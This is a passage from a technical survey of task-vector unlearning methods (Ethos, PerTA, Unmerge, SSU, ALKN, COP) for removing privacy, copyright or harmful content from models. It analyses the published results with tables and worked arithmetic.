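| Plain subtraction | 1.0% | 16.6 |
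| Filter, no clean vector | 1.5% | 16.6 |
| Clean vector, no filter | 1.0% | 12.7 |
| Ethos (both) | 0.0% | 12.6 |

The clean vector accounts for nearly all of the improvement over plain subtraction. The filter alone performs no better than plain subtraction, and when combined with the clean vector it improves perplexity by only 0.1 and removes the last percent of toxic text.

Simple addition would explain this. If the clean vector is format + politeness and the toxic one is format + toxicity, the edit without the filter comes to

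(1 − λ) × format + politeness − λ × toxicity.

At λ = 0.6, plain subtraction removes 60 percent of the format, while this edit increases it by 40 percent. Using the clean text separates the shared part without the decomposition.

The filter's gains were similarly small in other tests. When Gao and colleagues detoxified Alpaca-7B, an instruction-following version of Llama, toxic replies fell from 10.5 percent to 6 percent without the filter and 5 percent with it, a difference of two replies on 200 instructions. Scores on five tests of general ability stayed about the same. They also tried to reduce stereotyping in GPT-2, which they measured with a score on which 50 means no preference for stereotypes. The gender score fell from 68.7 to 62.7 with plain subtraction and 62.6 with the filter. For race, plain subtraction did slightly better.

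They also tried to make GPT-Neo forget passages from the Pile, the text collection it had trained on. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether it continued with exactly the next 50. The 1.3-billion-weight model did so for 44.7 percent of the passages. Plain subtraction at λ = 1 cut this to 3.8 percent and Ethos to 4.4 percent, with perplexity rising from 11.3 to 11.8 in both cases. A GPT-2 model of similar size that had never seen the Pile scored 1.9 percent. This experiment used no clean vector, so the similar results of the two methods fit the view that the filter adds little by itself.

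The GPT-Neo result is more interesting as evidence about plain subtraction. As in MUSE, the vector came from training the model further on text it had already seen, but here subtracting it removed most of the exact recall. GPT-Neo had memorised fewer than half of the passages perfectly, so it still had something to learn from them. Gao and colleagues also trained LoRA adapters instead of all the weights. Either difference might explain why subtraction worked here but not in MUSE. The test for exact recall counts one wrong token in 50 as forgetting, but partial matches fell as well.

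### PerTA: a factor for every weight

Cai and colleagues scale each weight's entry separately. Their method, PerTA (per-parameter task arithmetic), measures the gradient of the loss once on the forget set and once on the retain set, without changing the model. If these are g_f and g_r for some weight, the factor for that weight is

w = |g_f| / (|g_f| + |g_r|),

plus a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero. A second version squares both gradients first. For gradient sizes of 3 for forgetting and 1 for retaining, the factor is 3/4 = 0.75, or 9/10 = 0.9 with squares. With the sizes swapped, it is 0.25 or 0.1. The edited model is

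θ_new = θ_full − w × (θ_forget − θ₀), weight by weight,

where θ₀ is the base model and θ_forget the base after it has learned the forget set.

A uniform factor scales every entry of the vector equally, whether the weight matters more to the forget set or the retain set. Suppose the vector has an entry of 0.2 for each of two weights. The first weight has a gradient of 3 on the forget set and 1 on the retain set, and the second has the reverse. A uniform factor of 0.5 subtracts 0.1 from both. PerTA subtracts 0.15 from the first weight, which matters more to the forget set, and 0.05 from the second.

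Cai and colleagues found that real weights differ in this way. They examined a request to remove 1 percent of TOFU's authors and picked the 30 weights with the largest values in the negated vector. Subtraction moved most of these weights in the direction that raises the loss on the retained authors. Across other weights, the relation between the vector and the gradient of that loss varied, so no single factor would suit every weight.

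That shows a uniform factor is imperfect, but not how much individual factors improve on it. The fairest comparison is with uniform subtraction that forgets equally well. Uniform subtraction at λ = 0.5 kept more about the retained authors than PerTA did in nearly every case, but it also forgot less. The last column below estimates what a uniform factor would have kept at PerTA's level of forgetting, by interpolating linearly between the scores at λ = 0.5 and λ = 1. The scores are extraction strength for the 1-billion-weight Llama model, and a retrained model scores about 0.75 on the retain set.

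| Authors removed | Version | Forget set | Retain set | Retain set, uniform factor (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Plain gradients | 0.075 | 0.551 | below 0.36 |
| 1% | Squared | 0.085 | 0.600 | 0.39 |
| 5% | Plain gradients | 0.069 | 0.310 | 0.27 |
| 5% | Squared | 0.077 | 0.348 | 0.32 |
| 10% | Plain gradients | 0.071 | 0.266 | 0.25 |
| 10% | Squared | 0.077 | 0.295 | 0.28 |

By this rough estimate, the individual factors help a lot when the request covers two authors but hardly at all when it covers twenty. Even with PerTA, the model that forgot twenty authors also lost well over half of what it could recite about the others.

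PerTA has a clearer advantage in forget quality, the p-value from comparing the edited model with a retrained one. With 10 percent of the authors removed, forget quality was about 0.08 for PerTA with plain gradients and 0.002 for uniform subtraction at 0.5. Cai and colleagues also tried many other uniform values. The best did reasonably well, but the results changed sharply from one value to the next. PerTA gets near a good setting without such a search, which is part of its appeal.

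They also tried random factors between 0 and 1. Scores on the forget set varied enormously between runs, as if each run had used one random factor for the whole vector. If every weight had its own random factor, the effects should average out and each run should give much the same result as using 0.5 for every weight. Shuffling PerTA's factors among the weights would be a better control, because it would show whether it matters which weight gets which factor.

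Larger models kept more of the knowledge they were meant to retain. After forgetting 10 percent of the authors with plain gradients, the 3-billion-weight model scored 0.432 on the retain set, about half the retrained model's score. An 8-billion-weight model that forgot 5 percent scored 0.882, close to the retrained model's 0.992. But it forgot too little, scoring 0.164 on the forget set against the retrained model's 0.074, and its forget quality was only about 0.00003.

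The improvement on MUSE's news articles was much more dramatic, because plain subtraction from the base model had destroyed nearly everything there.

| Model | Reciting forgotten articles | Questions on the forget set | Questions on the retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 57.9 | 64.4 | 55.5 |
| PerTA, plain gradients | 17.6 | 38.8 | 41.6 |
| PerTA, squared | 19.1 | 38.5 | 46.4 |
| Retrained | 20.2 | 32.8 | 56.0 |

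The edited model gave the half-life of plutonium correctly, where plain subtraction had produced nonsense. When Cai and colleagues asked it to name a tour guide from a forgotten article, it invented an Italian guide. They count this as a success, since a retrained model would also make something up. But they don't report MUSE results for scaling the whole vector by 0.5, so some of the improvement may come from subtracting less.

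PerTA needs the base model and a sample of the retain set. A fifth of the data gave nearly the same results as all of it, and computing the factors from that sample took under half a minute on the smallest model.

Because the formula averages gradients over the retained examples, a weight that matters to many of them can still have an average gradient near zero. If one retained example has a gradient of +2 and another −2, the average is 0, and PerTA wrongly treats the weight as free to change. Squaring the average doesn't help, because the result is still 0. Cai and colleagues present the squared version as an approximation to the Fisher information, a standard measure of how sensitive a model is to each weight. But the Fisher information averages the squares, which would give 4 here.

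### Unmerge: estimating the forget component from activations

*Unmerge* starts with the whole change in weights from training on the forget and retain sets together, then determines which part of it to subtract.

The method relies on how training changes a layer's weights. A layer multiplies its input, a list of activations, by a weight matrix. Each training step on an example adds some multiple of that example's input to each row of the matrix. The weight changes learned from the forget set therefore lie mostly along the directions of the forget inputs. If retained inputs have no component along those directions, the developer can change the weights along them without affecting the layer's outputs for retained inputs.

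Unmerge runs both sets through the model and finds the main directions of the activations in each layer, typically 16 to 128 of them. Let P_F and P_R be the projections onto the forget and retain directions, and τ_both the whole change from training. For each layer, the method looks for the component τ_F that minimises

‖(τ_both − τ_F)P_F‖² + ρ‖τ_FP_R‖² + γ‖τ_F‖².

The first term is small when τ_F accounts for everything the layer learned along the forget directions. The second penalises τ_F's overlap with the retained activations, and the third penalises its size. The edited weights are then θ_full − λτ_F.

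The case of one forget direction and one retained direction shows what the penalty does. Let both have length 1, let c be their overlap (the cosine of the angle between them), and consider a layer with a single output. If training changed the weights by a along the forget direction, and the edit is to subtract b along it, the three terms become

(a − b)² + ρb²c² + γb².

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to b is zero:

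−2(a − b) + 2ρc²b + 2γb = 0,

which gives

b = a / (1 + γ + ρc²).

For γ = 0.5 and ρ = 5, values from the image experiments, the edit shrinks so that a retained input of length 1 along its own direction changes by b × c.

| Overlap c | Share subtracted (b/a) | Change for the retained input, as a share of a |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

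With one direction, the penalty is no better than choosing a smaller λ. The retained input changes by c times as much as the forget input, so raising λ to restore the forgetting also restores the damage. The penalty helps when there are several directions. If one has an overlap of 0 and another has an overlap of 0.9, Unmerge subtracts 67 percent of the first and 18 percent of the second, so more of the forgetting comes from the direction that can be subtracted without damage.

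The researchers tested the method mainly on image classifiers, removing groups of related categories such as five kinds of tree. The table shows the versions of Unmerge that came closest to retraining when the network started from pretrained weights. The CIFAR-100 figures are averages over three groups, and the Tiny ImageNet figures are for cats and dogs.

| Method | CIFAR-100: removed / retained / new pictures | Tiny ImageNet: removed / retained / new pictures |
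|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0% / 100% / 80.5% | 0% / 100% / 74.5% |
| Plain subtraction | 2.3% / 95.1% / 72.8% | 0.3% / 89.7% / 62.6% |
| NegMerge | 3.4% / 95.8% / 73.5% | 0.9% / 91.6% / 64.3% |
| Unmerge | 0.1% / 99.8% / 79.3% | 0.0% / 99.9% / 73.6% |

Unmerge nearly matched retraining, and on CIFAR-100 it took eight seconds. Most of the gain came from the overlap penalty. The researchers combined the three gaps from retraining into one score, where 1 is a perfect match. In six tests with trees, the scores were between 0.95 and 0.99 with the penalty, and between 0.50 and 0.96 when the researchers removed it and retuned λ.

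Editing only the later layers also helped, raising accuracy on retained and new pictures by two to five points. The average overlap between forget and retained directions was 0.8 to 1.0 in the first layers, which detect edges and textures found in every picture, and 0.4 to 0.6 in the last block.

Unmerge needs the weights from before training and one or two passes over both sets. It also works, though sometimes less well, if the developer treats the starting weights as zero. Using a different pretrained checkpoint by mistake ruined the model, because the task vector then also included all the differences between the two checkpoints.

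### A preliminary test on Llama

The same paper includes a small study in which Llama-3.2-3B had to forget 20 authors from the TOFU benchmark. The method failed when applied the same way as for images. The forget and retained directions overlapped by 0.87 to 0.91 on average, and the probability of correct answers fell on the forget and retained sets together.

To get around this, the researchers first removed the 1,024 main retained directions from the forget activations, then looked for forget directions in what was left. They set ρ to zero because the removal had already dealt with the overlap. They compared the result with RMU, which trains a model to scramble its activations on unwanted text.

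| Model | Forget quality | Model utility | Probability of the forgotten answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 4 × 10⁻²⁷ | 0.666 | 0.951 |
| RMU | 0.094 | 0.633 | 0.037 |
| Unmerge | 0.131 | 0.630 | 0.200 |
| Retrained | 1 | 0.650 | 0.124 |

These are good scores for an edit that involved no training. Cai and colleagues seem to have used the same starting model, since their scores for it match, so these results can be compared with PerTA's. PerTA with plain gradients had a forget quality of about 0.02 and a utility of 0.649, so it matched the retrained model less closely on the forgotten authors but kept more utility.

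However, the researchers tuned Unmerge using the retrained model, which a developer wouldn't have, and left RMU at its default settings. They tested one model, one forget set and one random seed. They also don't report extraction strength on the retained authors, where subtraction did most of its damage on TOFU.

The edit needed an unusually high strength, λ = 64, compared with at most 2.5 for images. The directions left after the removal carried very little of what training had changed, so the edit had to magnify them. *Unmerge* acknowledges that this extrapolates along directions private to the forget set and doesn't really remove what the model learned in fine-tuning.

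### Predicting which requests will fail

Before changing the model, Unmerge can compute a separability score:

S = (share of the variation in forget activations that the chosen directions capture) × (1 − average overlap with retained directions).

For the trees, in a network trained from scratch, S was 0.438 × (1 − 0.611) = 0.17. For 2,500 pictures picked at random from all the categories, it was 0.421 × (1 − 0.832) = 0.07. As the low score suggested, accuracy on the removed and retained pictures fell together as λ rose, because random pictures have nothing in common that the other pictures lack.

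A different kind of failure may not show up in the score. In another test, the goal was to forget half the pictures of each tree and keep the other half. S was again 0.17 because trees as a group are still easy to separate from everything else, even though nothing separates the pictures to forget from the ones to keep.

| Model (trained from scratch) | Removed tree pictures | Retained tree pictures |
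|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 70.6% | 99.9% |
| Unmerge | 72.1% | 72.4% |

On the removed half of the trees, Unmerge matched retraining by making the network worse at trees in general. Overall accuracy on retained pictures stayed above 99 percent because trees made up under 3 percent of them. A high score therefore means that the forget set has a distinctive subject, but not that the retain set is free of that subject. A privacy request about one novelist is harder to meet, because the model should still know other novelists.

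The score isn't comparable across datasets either. Groups of categories in Tiny ImageNet scored between 0.07 and 0.10, as low as the random pictures in CIFAR-100, but Unmerge could remove them. For images, dividing by the score of a random subset from the same dataset corrects for this. On Llama, the ratio was misleading, because it was 2.8 to 3.4, higher than for the trees, even though the directions failed to separate the authors. The undivided score was 0.03 to 0.05, low enough to suggest the failure.

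### When both kinds of content use the same weights

Two kinds of content can share weights without interfering if they use them in different combinations. Suppose the forget set has the gradient (1, 3) across two weights and the retain set has (3, −1). Both sets use both weights, but their overlap is 3 − 3 = 0. Subtracting the vector (0.1, 0.3) lowers the forget output by 0.1 + 0.9 = 1 and changes the retained output by 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.

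A method that works with directions, such as Unmerge, can leave such a vector unchanged. PerTA scales each weight separately, here by factors of 1/4 and 3/4, which turns the vector into (0.025, 0.225). Subtracting this changes the forget output by only 0.7 and changes the retained output by 0.15, whereas plain subtraction did not change the retained output at all. The example is artificial, but it shows that protecting individual weights can disrupt a cancellation that kept the retained output unchanged.

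When both kinds of content use the same direction, none of the four methods can remove one without the other.

| Method | Material needed besides the unwanted text | Treatment of a fully shared direction |
|---|---|---|
| SKU | Ordinary questions | Subtracts whatever the vector holds there |
| Ethos | Clean text of the same kind | Adds it back with the clean vector, then subtracts it if the change was large |
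| PerTA | Base model, sample of the retain set | Subtracts half if the two gradients are equal |
| Unmerge | Starting weights, a pass over the retain set | Subtracts 1/(1 + γ + ρ) of it |

If everything is shared, PerTA and Unmerge amount to plain subtraction with a smaller λ, and they lose less because they remove less. This is the case of closely aligned tasks, where theoretical work found no positive strength that removes one task and spares the other.

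Whether to subtract the shared part depends on the reason for the removal. Someone handling a privacy or copyright request can leave it in place, as retraining would, and try to remove only the details specific to the forget set. A developer removing a dangerous ability may have to subtract the shared part too, since it could make up most of the ability. For example, a model may also need most of what it knows about growing a dangerous virus to answer questions about vaccines. The developer then has to decide how much harmless knowledge to give up.

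## Handling one removal request after another

Wuerkaixi and colleagues give the example of a blogging site that trained a language model on its users' posts. Occasionally, a user closes an account and asks the company to remove their posts from the model. The company can collect these requests and process them in periodic rounds, as *ICCU* (2026) assumes developers will do. But the legal deadline for privacy requests limits the wait to about a month, so the company will soon have to edit a model it has already edited.

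Successive requests often resemble one another. Posts on one site share a format and a range of subjects, and a novelist who wants one book removed may later ask for its sequel. The damage a removal does depends on how closely its forget set resembles both the retained material and earlier forget sets.

### Two ways the damage grows

Wuerkaixi and colleagues distinguish two problems. Accumulative decline is the loss of utility that adds up over successive removals. Cascading degradation is the extra loss when a request covers material the model has already partly forgotten because of earlier removals.

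Suppose a model has a utility score of 60, and removing either of two bloggers' posts from the original model would lower that score by 4 points. If one blogger writes about tax law and the other about gardening, removing both might leave a score of 52, an example of accumulative decline.

Now suppose both bloggers write about gardening in a similar style. Removing the first blogger's posts also lowers the probability the model gives the second blogger's text, say from 0.9 to 0.6. The second removal then needs only a small change, but the company applies its usual procedure at full strength. The model over-forgets the second blogger's posts, and its score falls by 7 points instead of 4, to 49. Of the 11 points lost in total, 8 are accumulative decline and 3 are cascading degradation.

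A gentler removal method would reduce the first kind of loss. To avoid the second, the company has to check how much the model has already forgotten and adjust the strength of the removal accordingly.

### News articles and books in sequence

Lee and colleagues ran MUSE's test of four successive requests on gradient ascent, NPO and versions of both that also try to preserve performance on the retain set. Utility tended to fall significantly as the requests accumulated. The researchers also write in their introduction that task vectors handle successive requests poorly, but their plotted results don't include task vectors.

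Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested plain subtraction in *Avoiding Copyright Infringement via Large Language Model Unlearning*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) and Mistral (7 billion) on ten books from Project Gutenberg, including *Pride and Prejudice* and a Sherlock Holmes collection. They then removed the books one at a time, ten from Llama and six from Mistral. At each step they fine-tuned the current model on the next book, using a LoRA adapter, and subtracted the whole resulting task vector (λ = 1).

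The table shows accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. SSU (stable sequential unlearning) is their modified version of subtraction.

| Books removed | Llama, plain subtraction | Llama, SSU | Mistral, plain subtraction | Mistral, SSU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.2% | 66.2% | 60.7% | 60.7% |
| 1 | 66.2% | 66.3% | 60.2% | 60.5% |
| 2 | 58.5% | 65.2% | 59.4% | 60.3% |
| 4 | 49.8% | 64.3% | 55.8% | 60.0% |
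| 6 | 31.2% | 63.0% | 0% | 59.8% |
| 8 | 35.2% | 62.6% | – | – |
| 10 | 0% | 60.2% | – | – |

With plain subtraction, MMLU accuracy fell to zero at the ninth book for Llama and the fifth for Mistral. Guessing among four options would give 25 percent, so these models had stopped producing usable answers. The collapse was hard to foresee from a conversation test, on which Llama still scored 7.9 out of 10 after eight books, when its MMLU accuracy had nearly halved. Its conversation score then fell to 4.2 after the ninth.

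Dou and colleagues attribute the collapse to uncontrolled drift in the weights. Each vector starts from the previously edited model, and nothing limits how far the weights move from the original over the series. They cut the learning rate tenfold, starting with the sixth book for Llama and the fourth for Mistral, but both models still collapsed.

SSU changes the fine-tuning in two ways. Like SKU, it adds mismatched pairs, here the opening of one passage with the continuation of another. It also uses a saliency mask, which lets fine-tuning change a weight only if the loss is sensitive to it:

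mask = 1 if |gradient| ≥ γ, and 0 otherwise.

The mask limits changes to weights whose gradients exceed a threshold, γ, in magnitude. If three weights have gradients of 0.9, 0.1 and −0.8, and γ is 0.5, only the first and third change. Dou and colleagues set γ one standard deviation from the average gradient. General ability fell faster as more books were removed if they left out the mask, and the model forgot less if they left out the mismatched pairs.

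These results are good evidence that SSU is stable, but weak evidence about whether it makes models forget memorised text, because the models had hardly memorised the books. Before any removal, Llama's continuations had ROUGE-L scores of 0.146 to 0.179 on the ten books, compared with 0.138 on other books from the same library. After SSU removed the tenth book, the score on that book had only fallen from 0.146 to 0.139. Dou and colleagues also found that, with every unlearning method they tried, scores on previously removed books sometimes rose again as they removed later ones.

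### Separating the two effects

A falling utility score doesn't show how much of the loss is cascading degradation. To find out, Wuerkaixi and colleagues made a model forget five groups of TOFU's invented authors in turn, using NPO combined with training on the retain set. Before each removal, the probability that the model gave to the correct answers about the next group had already fallen substantially from its original level.

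They then removed each group separately, starting from the original model each time, and adjusted the learning rates so that both procedures produced about the same amount of forgetting. Each removal reduced utility more in the sequence than it did separately, and the difference grew over the five requests. In another comparison, they removed all the groups requested so far in a single operation. Utility then fell only mildly as the number of groups grew, whereas it fell steeply when they removed the groups successively. Removing groups in sequence therefore did more harm than the amount of material removed would explain.

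Similarity between requests also seemed to matter. In a series of seven requests that alternated between news articles and Harry Potter books, utility dropped only slightly when the subject first changed from news to Harry Potter, and less than it did between two Harry Potter requests in a row. When the third request returned to news, the comparison methods lost much more utility.

The controlled comparisons used NPO, so they don't measure cascading degradation under subtraction. Wuerkaixi and colleagues tested plain subtraction on five successive TOFU requests, each covering four authors. The utility of Phi-1.5 fell with each request, from 0.524 to 0.483, 0.458, 0.387, 0.325 and 0.296.

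Cascading may also have occurred. After its removal, the first group had a ROUGE-L score of 0.396, while the fifth had 0.303, so subtraction removed more of the fifth. Yet Wuerkaixi and colleagues say they halved the learning rate after each request for the methods they compared with their own, which should have made the later edits weaker. Earlier subtractions had probably already removed some of the later groups. Without separate subtractions for comparison, we cannot tell how much utility the model lost as a result.

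### Why half-forgotten text leads to larger edits

Wuerkaixi and colleagues prove a version of the effect for gradient ascent on logistic regression, the two-label classifier in their earlier comparison with task vectors. Their proposition concerns two forget sets of n examples each and makes these assumptions:

- Every example in the first set has a counterpart in the second, with the same label and a positive overlap (inner product).
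- Examples that aren't counterparts overlap very little, by an amount of order 1/n in the proof.
- Unlearning the second set takes the same number of steps, T, whether or not the first set came before it.

Let X be the matrix whose rows are the second set's examples, and Δθ the change in the weights while the model unlearns that set. Then

‖XΔθ‖ after unlearning the first set > ‖XΔθ‖ when starting from the original model + TC√n,

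where C is a positive constant. In words, unlearning the second set changes the model's scores on it more if the model has already unlearned a related set. Each step of gradient ascent is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct label, so if the first removal lowers p from 0.9 to 0.6, the next step is four times as large.

The proposition assumes a fixed number of steps. A developer who instead stopped once the second set was forgotten would take fewer steps, which could cancel the effect. The proposition also concerns scores on the forget set, so showing a loss of utility requires a further argument.

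It doesn't cover subtraction either, but a similar mechanism applies because fine-tuning steps are also proportional to 1 − p. Half-remembered text therefore gives a longer vector, and subtracting that vector has a larger effect.

A model with one weight shows how this can keep growing from one request to the next. Suppose every request contains an element the model should keep, such as a question format. The model's score for the format equals its weight, and the format's initial probability is 0.90. For each request, the developer fine-tunes the current model for ten steps of size 1 and subtracts the whole task vector.

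| Request | Length of the vector | Probability of the shared format afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 1.15 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 3.69 | 0.005 |

The first subtraction does little harm, but the fourth ruins the model even though the procedure is the same each time. Dou and colleagues' models declined similarly before they collapsed. The bounded loss slows the growth of a single task vector, but it doesn't protect the model from a series of subtractions, because each one gives the next round of fine-tuning more to relearn. The effect would be weaker with Adam, the optimiser that Wuerkaixi and colleagues used, because Adam rescales gradients, so the step size depends less on 1 − p.

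### ALKN: adjusting the fine-tuning to what is left

Wuerkaixi and colleagues designed ALKN (adaptive localization of knowledge negation) to address both problems. For each request, it fine-tunes the current model on the new forget set and subtracts the resulting task vector, scaled by λ = 0.8. Its fine-tuning differs from that of plain subtraction in three ways.

The first part is a soft label, meant to lower the training target for text that the model has half forgotten. Before fine-tuning, ALKN records the probability p₀ that the current model gives to each correct token. The label is

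ỹ = 1/(1 + e^(−s(p₀ − 1))), with s = 10,

and the loss for that token becomes −ỹ log p instead of −log p. The training signal at the start of fine-tuning is then roughly ỹ(1 − p₀) instead of 1 − p₀.

| Starting probability p₀ | Soft label ỹ | Ordinary signal | ALKN's signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.1 | 0.027 |
| 0.6 | 0.018 | 0.4 | 0.007 |
| 0.3 | 0.0009 | 0.7 | 0.0006 |

Ordinary fine-tuning pushes the half-forgotten token (0.6) four times as hard as the well-remembered one (0.9), while ALKN pushes it about a quarter as hard. In this loss, ỹ acts as a weight, not as the easier target that Wuerkaixi and colleagues describe, so training still pulls the probability towards 1, but more gently.

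The label depends only on the current probability, so a token that earlier removals have partly erased can get the same label as one the model never knew well. This could be a problem for privacy requests. If the model gives each digit of a phone number a probability of 0.3, it may still reveal the number occasionally, but ALKN would have little effect on those tokens.

The second part is a learned mask, meant to steer each request towards weights that earlier requests haven't used. Every weight has a running score m, which starts at zero and changes at each step:

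m ← m + λG_uG_r − μM.

Here G_u is the weight's gradient on the forget set, G_r is its gradient on the retain set, and M is 1 if an earlier request used the weight and 0 if not. μ sets the penalty for reuse. With λ = 0.8, G_u = 2, G_r = 1 and μ = 1, the score rises by 1.6 for an unused weight and by 0.6 for a used one. Fine-tuning starts with all weights free to change and gradually freezes those with the lowest scores, until only 30 percent are still free. With 30 percent of the weights for each request, at most three requests can end with no weights in common.

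The formula seems to have a sign error. Fine-tuning moves a weight against G_u, so subtraction moves it in the direction of G_u. If G_r has the same sign, that movement raises the loss on the retain set. The printed rule gives these weights the highest scores, so it would favour the changes that do the most harm. The derivation in the paper's appendix drops a minus sign. The researchers' code may have the correct sign, but someone who implemented the method from the formula would get the opposite of what the paper describes.

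The third part is a lower learning rate for weights used in earlier requests. It has no effect on the first request, but on later ones it is supposed to keep the model from unlearning the same shared features again.

### Results and the claim of 95 percent

The table gives the results for Phi-1.5 on the five TOFU requests. Wuerkaixi and colleagues treat a ROUGE-L score of about 0.35 on the forget set as sufficient forgetting. Each forget-set score is for the group of authors that the model has just forgotten.

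| Method | ROUGE-L, first group | ROUGE-L, fifth group | Utility after one request | Utility after five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.961 | 0.985 | 0.524 | 0.524 |
| Gradient ascent with retain set | 0.572 | 0.103 | 0.477 | 0.081 |
| NPO with retain set | 0.380 | 0.323 | 0.482 | 0.184 |
| SKU | 0.428 | 0.335 | 0.493 | 0.222 |
| Plain subtraction | 0.396 | 0.303 | 0.483 | 0.296 |
| ALKN | 0.370 | 0.331 | 0.513 | 0.453 |
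| ALKN without soft labels | 0.363 | 0.234 | 0.502 | 0.335 |
| ALKN without masks | 0.383 | 0.307 | 0.505 | 0.389 |
| ALKN without lower learning rates | 0.370 | 0.252 | 0.513 | 0.377 |

ALKN kept the most utility, and leaving out any one part lowered utility. But each reduced version also forgot more of the fifth group, so some of the full method's advantage comes from forgetting less. ALKN without masks and plain subtraction are fairer to compare because they forgot the fifth group about equally. ALKN without masks kept 0.389 of utility and plain subtraction kept 0.296, so the soft labels and lower learning rates seem to help.

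ALKN did less well on TOFU's forget quality score, which measures how closely a model matches the retrained one. After the fifth request, the full method scored 0.011, below plain subtraction (0.042) and well below ALKN without soft labels (0.57) or without masks (0.79).

In their introduction, Wuerkaixi and colleagues say that ALKN retains over 95 percent of the model's utility. The Phi-1.5 results don't support this, since 0.453 is 86 percent of 0.524. Wuerkaixi and colleagues also say that utility fell by less than 0.06 over the five requests, which is true only if the drop is measured from the utility after the first request. For Llama-2 on TOFU, utility ranged from 0.557 to 0.508 across the requests.

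The losses were larger when Llama-2 had to forget three Harry Potter books in turn. With ALKN, the model kept 66 percent of its original score on book-related knowledge it was meant to retain and 73 percent of its score on general text. The other methods did worse, and NPO with retain training left the model with a score of zero on both. On four successive sets of news articles, Wuerkaixi and colleagues report negligible loss with ALKN, while the models unlearned with NPO or gradient ascent, both with retain training, had lost all utility by the third or fourth set.

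The researchers built their own test of general text, called TRAVIS. They had each model generate thousands of sentences, used membership inference to pick those most likely to come from its training data, and kept more than 150 varied ones after checking them by hand. The model must complete each sentence from its first 70 percent. TRAVIS detects damage that narrower tests miss. When the researchers added random noise to the weights at 2 percent, the highest level they used, the TRAVIS score fell from 0.764 to 0.732, while the TOFU score fell by less than 0.001 and the Harry Potter score didn't change.

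### Tests by other researchers

Two later studies ran ALKN and got very different results. In *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections*, Belieni, Erthal and colleagues (2026) tested it on two Llama 3.2 models with five TOFU removal requests, each covering two authors.

| Model | Utility before | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | After 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
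| 1 billion weights | 0.599 | 0.534 | 0.338 | 0.018 | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| 3 billion weights | 0.667 | 0.436 | 0.084 | 0.042 | 0.040 | 0.040 |

ALKN destroyed both models, but the way Belieni and colleagues chose its settings may be partly responsible. They tried twelve combinations and kept the one with the highest harmonic mean of utility and forget quality. Forget quality is often tiny, so a broken model can score higher than a working one. A working model with a utility of 0.5 and a forget quality of 0.001 would score 0.002, while a broken one with a utility of 0.004 and a forget quality of 0.5 would score 0.008.

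This can't be the whole explanation, because ALKN's utility fell even when Belieni and colleagues chose settings by a different rule that doesn't use forget quality. In that test, which used the larger model and facts about real people that it had learned in pretraining, utility fell from 0.497 to 0.070 after the first request and was 0.156 after the fifth.

Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *FIT to Forget*, found a gradual decline over a much longer series. They measured utility by how closely the edited model matched a retrained one on the retain set, with 1 as a perfect match. For ALKN on Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, the score was 0.80 after 60 requests and 0.62 after 300. The match on the forget set fell from 0.84 to 0.60. Accuracy on MMLU was 62.2 percent at the end, compared with 66.0 for the retrained model. Their benchmark has 600 items, so each request can have contained at most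 two. Small requests may explain why the model still worked after 300 of them, and the number of requests alone evidently does not predict the damage well.

Belieni and colleagues also object to the idea behind ALKN's masks. Two requests can change entirely separate weights and still interfere, because every input passes through the whole network. In the earlier two-weight model, suppose the first request changes only the first weight and the second request changes only the second weight, lowering it by 0.5. The second request then lowers the output for the input (1, 1) by 0.5, even if that input belongs to the first forget set.

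What matters is how a change acts on the earlier inputs. A change ΔW to a layer's weights leaves the layer's output for an input x alone if

ΔWx = 0.

COP (continual orthogonal projection) stores the main directions of the activations from each forget set and removes those directions from every later training step. With retain training, COP raised the smaller Llama model's utility after five TOFU requests from 0.159 to 0.461 for gradient ascent and from 0.496 to 0.532 for NPO. Forgetting stayed about the same for NPO, but gradient ascent forgot less than it had without COP, when the model collapsed.

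Belieni and colleagues applied COP only to methods that train the model to forget, but it should also work with task vectors. The developer would subtract λΔW(I − P) instead of λΔW, where ΔW here is the layer's part of the task vector and P is the projection onto the stored directions. Each request leaves fewer directions available for later ones, however, and if a new forget set's activations lay entirely within the stored directions, there would be nothing left to subtract.

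### Adding up vectors from the original model

All of these methods start each request from the latest edited model. A developer could instead keep the original model, compute every task vector from it, and subtract the sum:

θ_new = θ − λ(τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τ_T).

The order of the requests would then make no difference, which *ICCU* lists as a requirement for successive unlearning. Earlier damage would also not make any vector larger. In the one-weight example, the probability of the shared format would be 0.33 after four requests, instead of 0.005.

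That is still a large drop from 0.90, because adding the vectors counts whatever the requests have in common once for each request. Suppose two vectors are (0.5, 0.3, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0.3), where the first entry represents a shared format and each of the other two represents facts about one author.

| Way of combining the vectors | Result |
|---|---|
| Sum | (1.0, 0.3, 0.3) |
| Average | (0.5, 0.15, 0.15) |
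| Fine-tuning once on both forget sets, if it learns the format once | (0.5, 0.3, 0.3) |

Subtracting the sum of the two task vectors removes the format twice. Subtracting their average removes it once, but removes only half of each author's facts. Lowering λ has the same drawback.

The overlap between vectors also determines how fast the total edit grows. If T vectors have the same length and every pair has cosine similarity c, their sum is √(T + T(T − 1)c) times as long as one vector.

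| Number of requests | c = 0 | c = 0.5 | c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 3.9 | 5 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 7.4 | 10 |

Vectors for unrelated tasks are often nearly orthogonal, as most of the CLIP vectors were, so the length of their sum would grow slowly as more are added. Vectors for requests from users of one website would probably have higher cosine similarity. Low similarity wouldn't guarantee that removals are safe, since many vectors could each do a little harm to the same retained ability.

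None of these studies tested such a sum on successive requests. The nearest evidence comes from Wuerkaixi and colleagues, who found that removing all the groups in one operation reduced utility less than removing them one after another. That experiment used NPO and corresponds to the last row of the first table, not to the sum. They call joint removal unrealistic because the developer would need the data from every earlier request.

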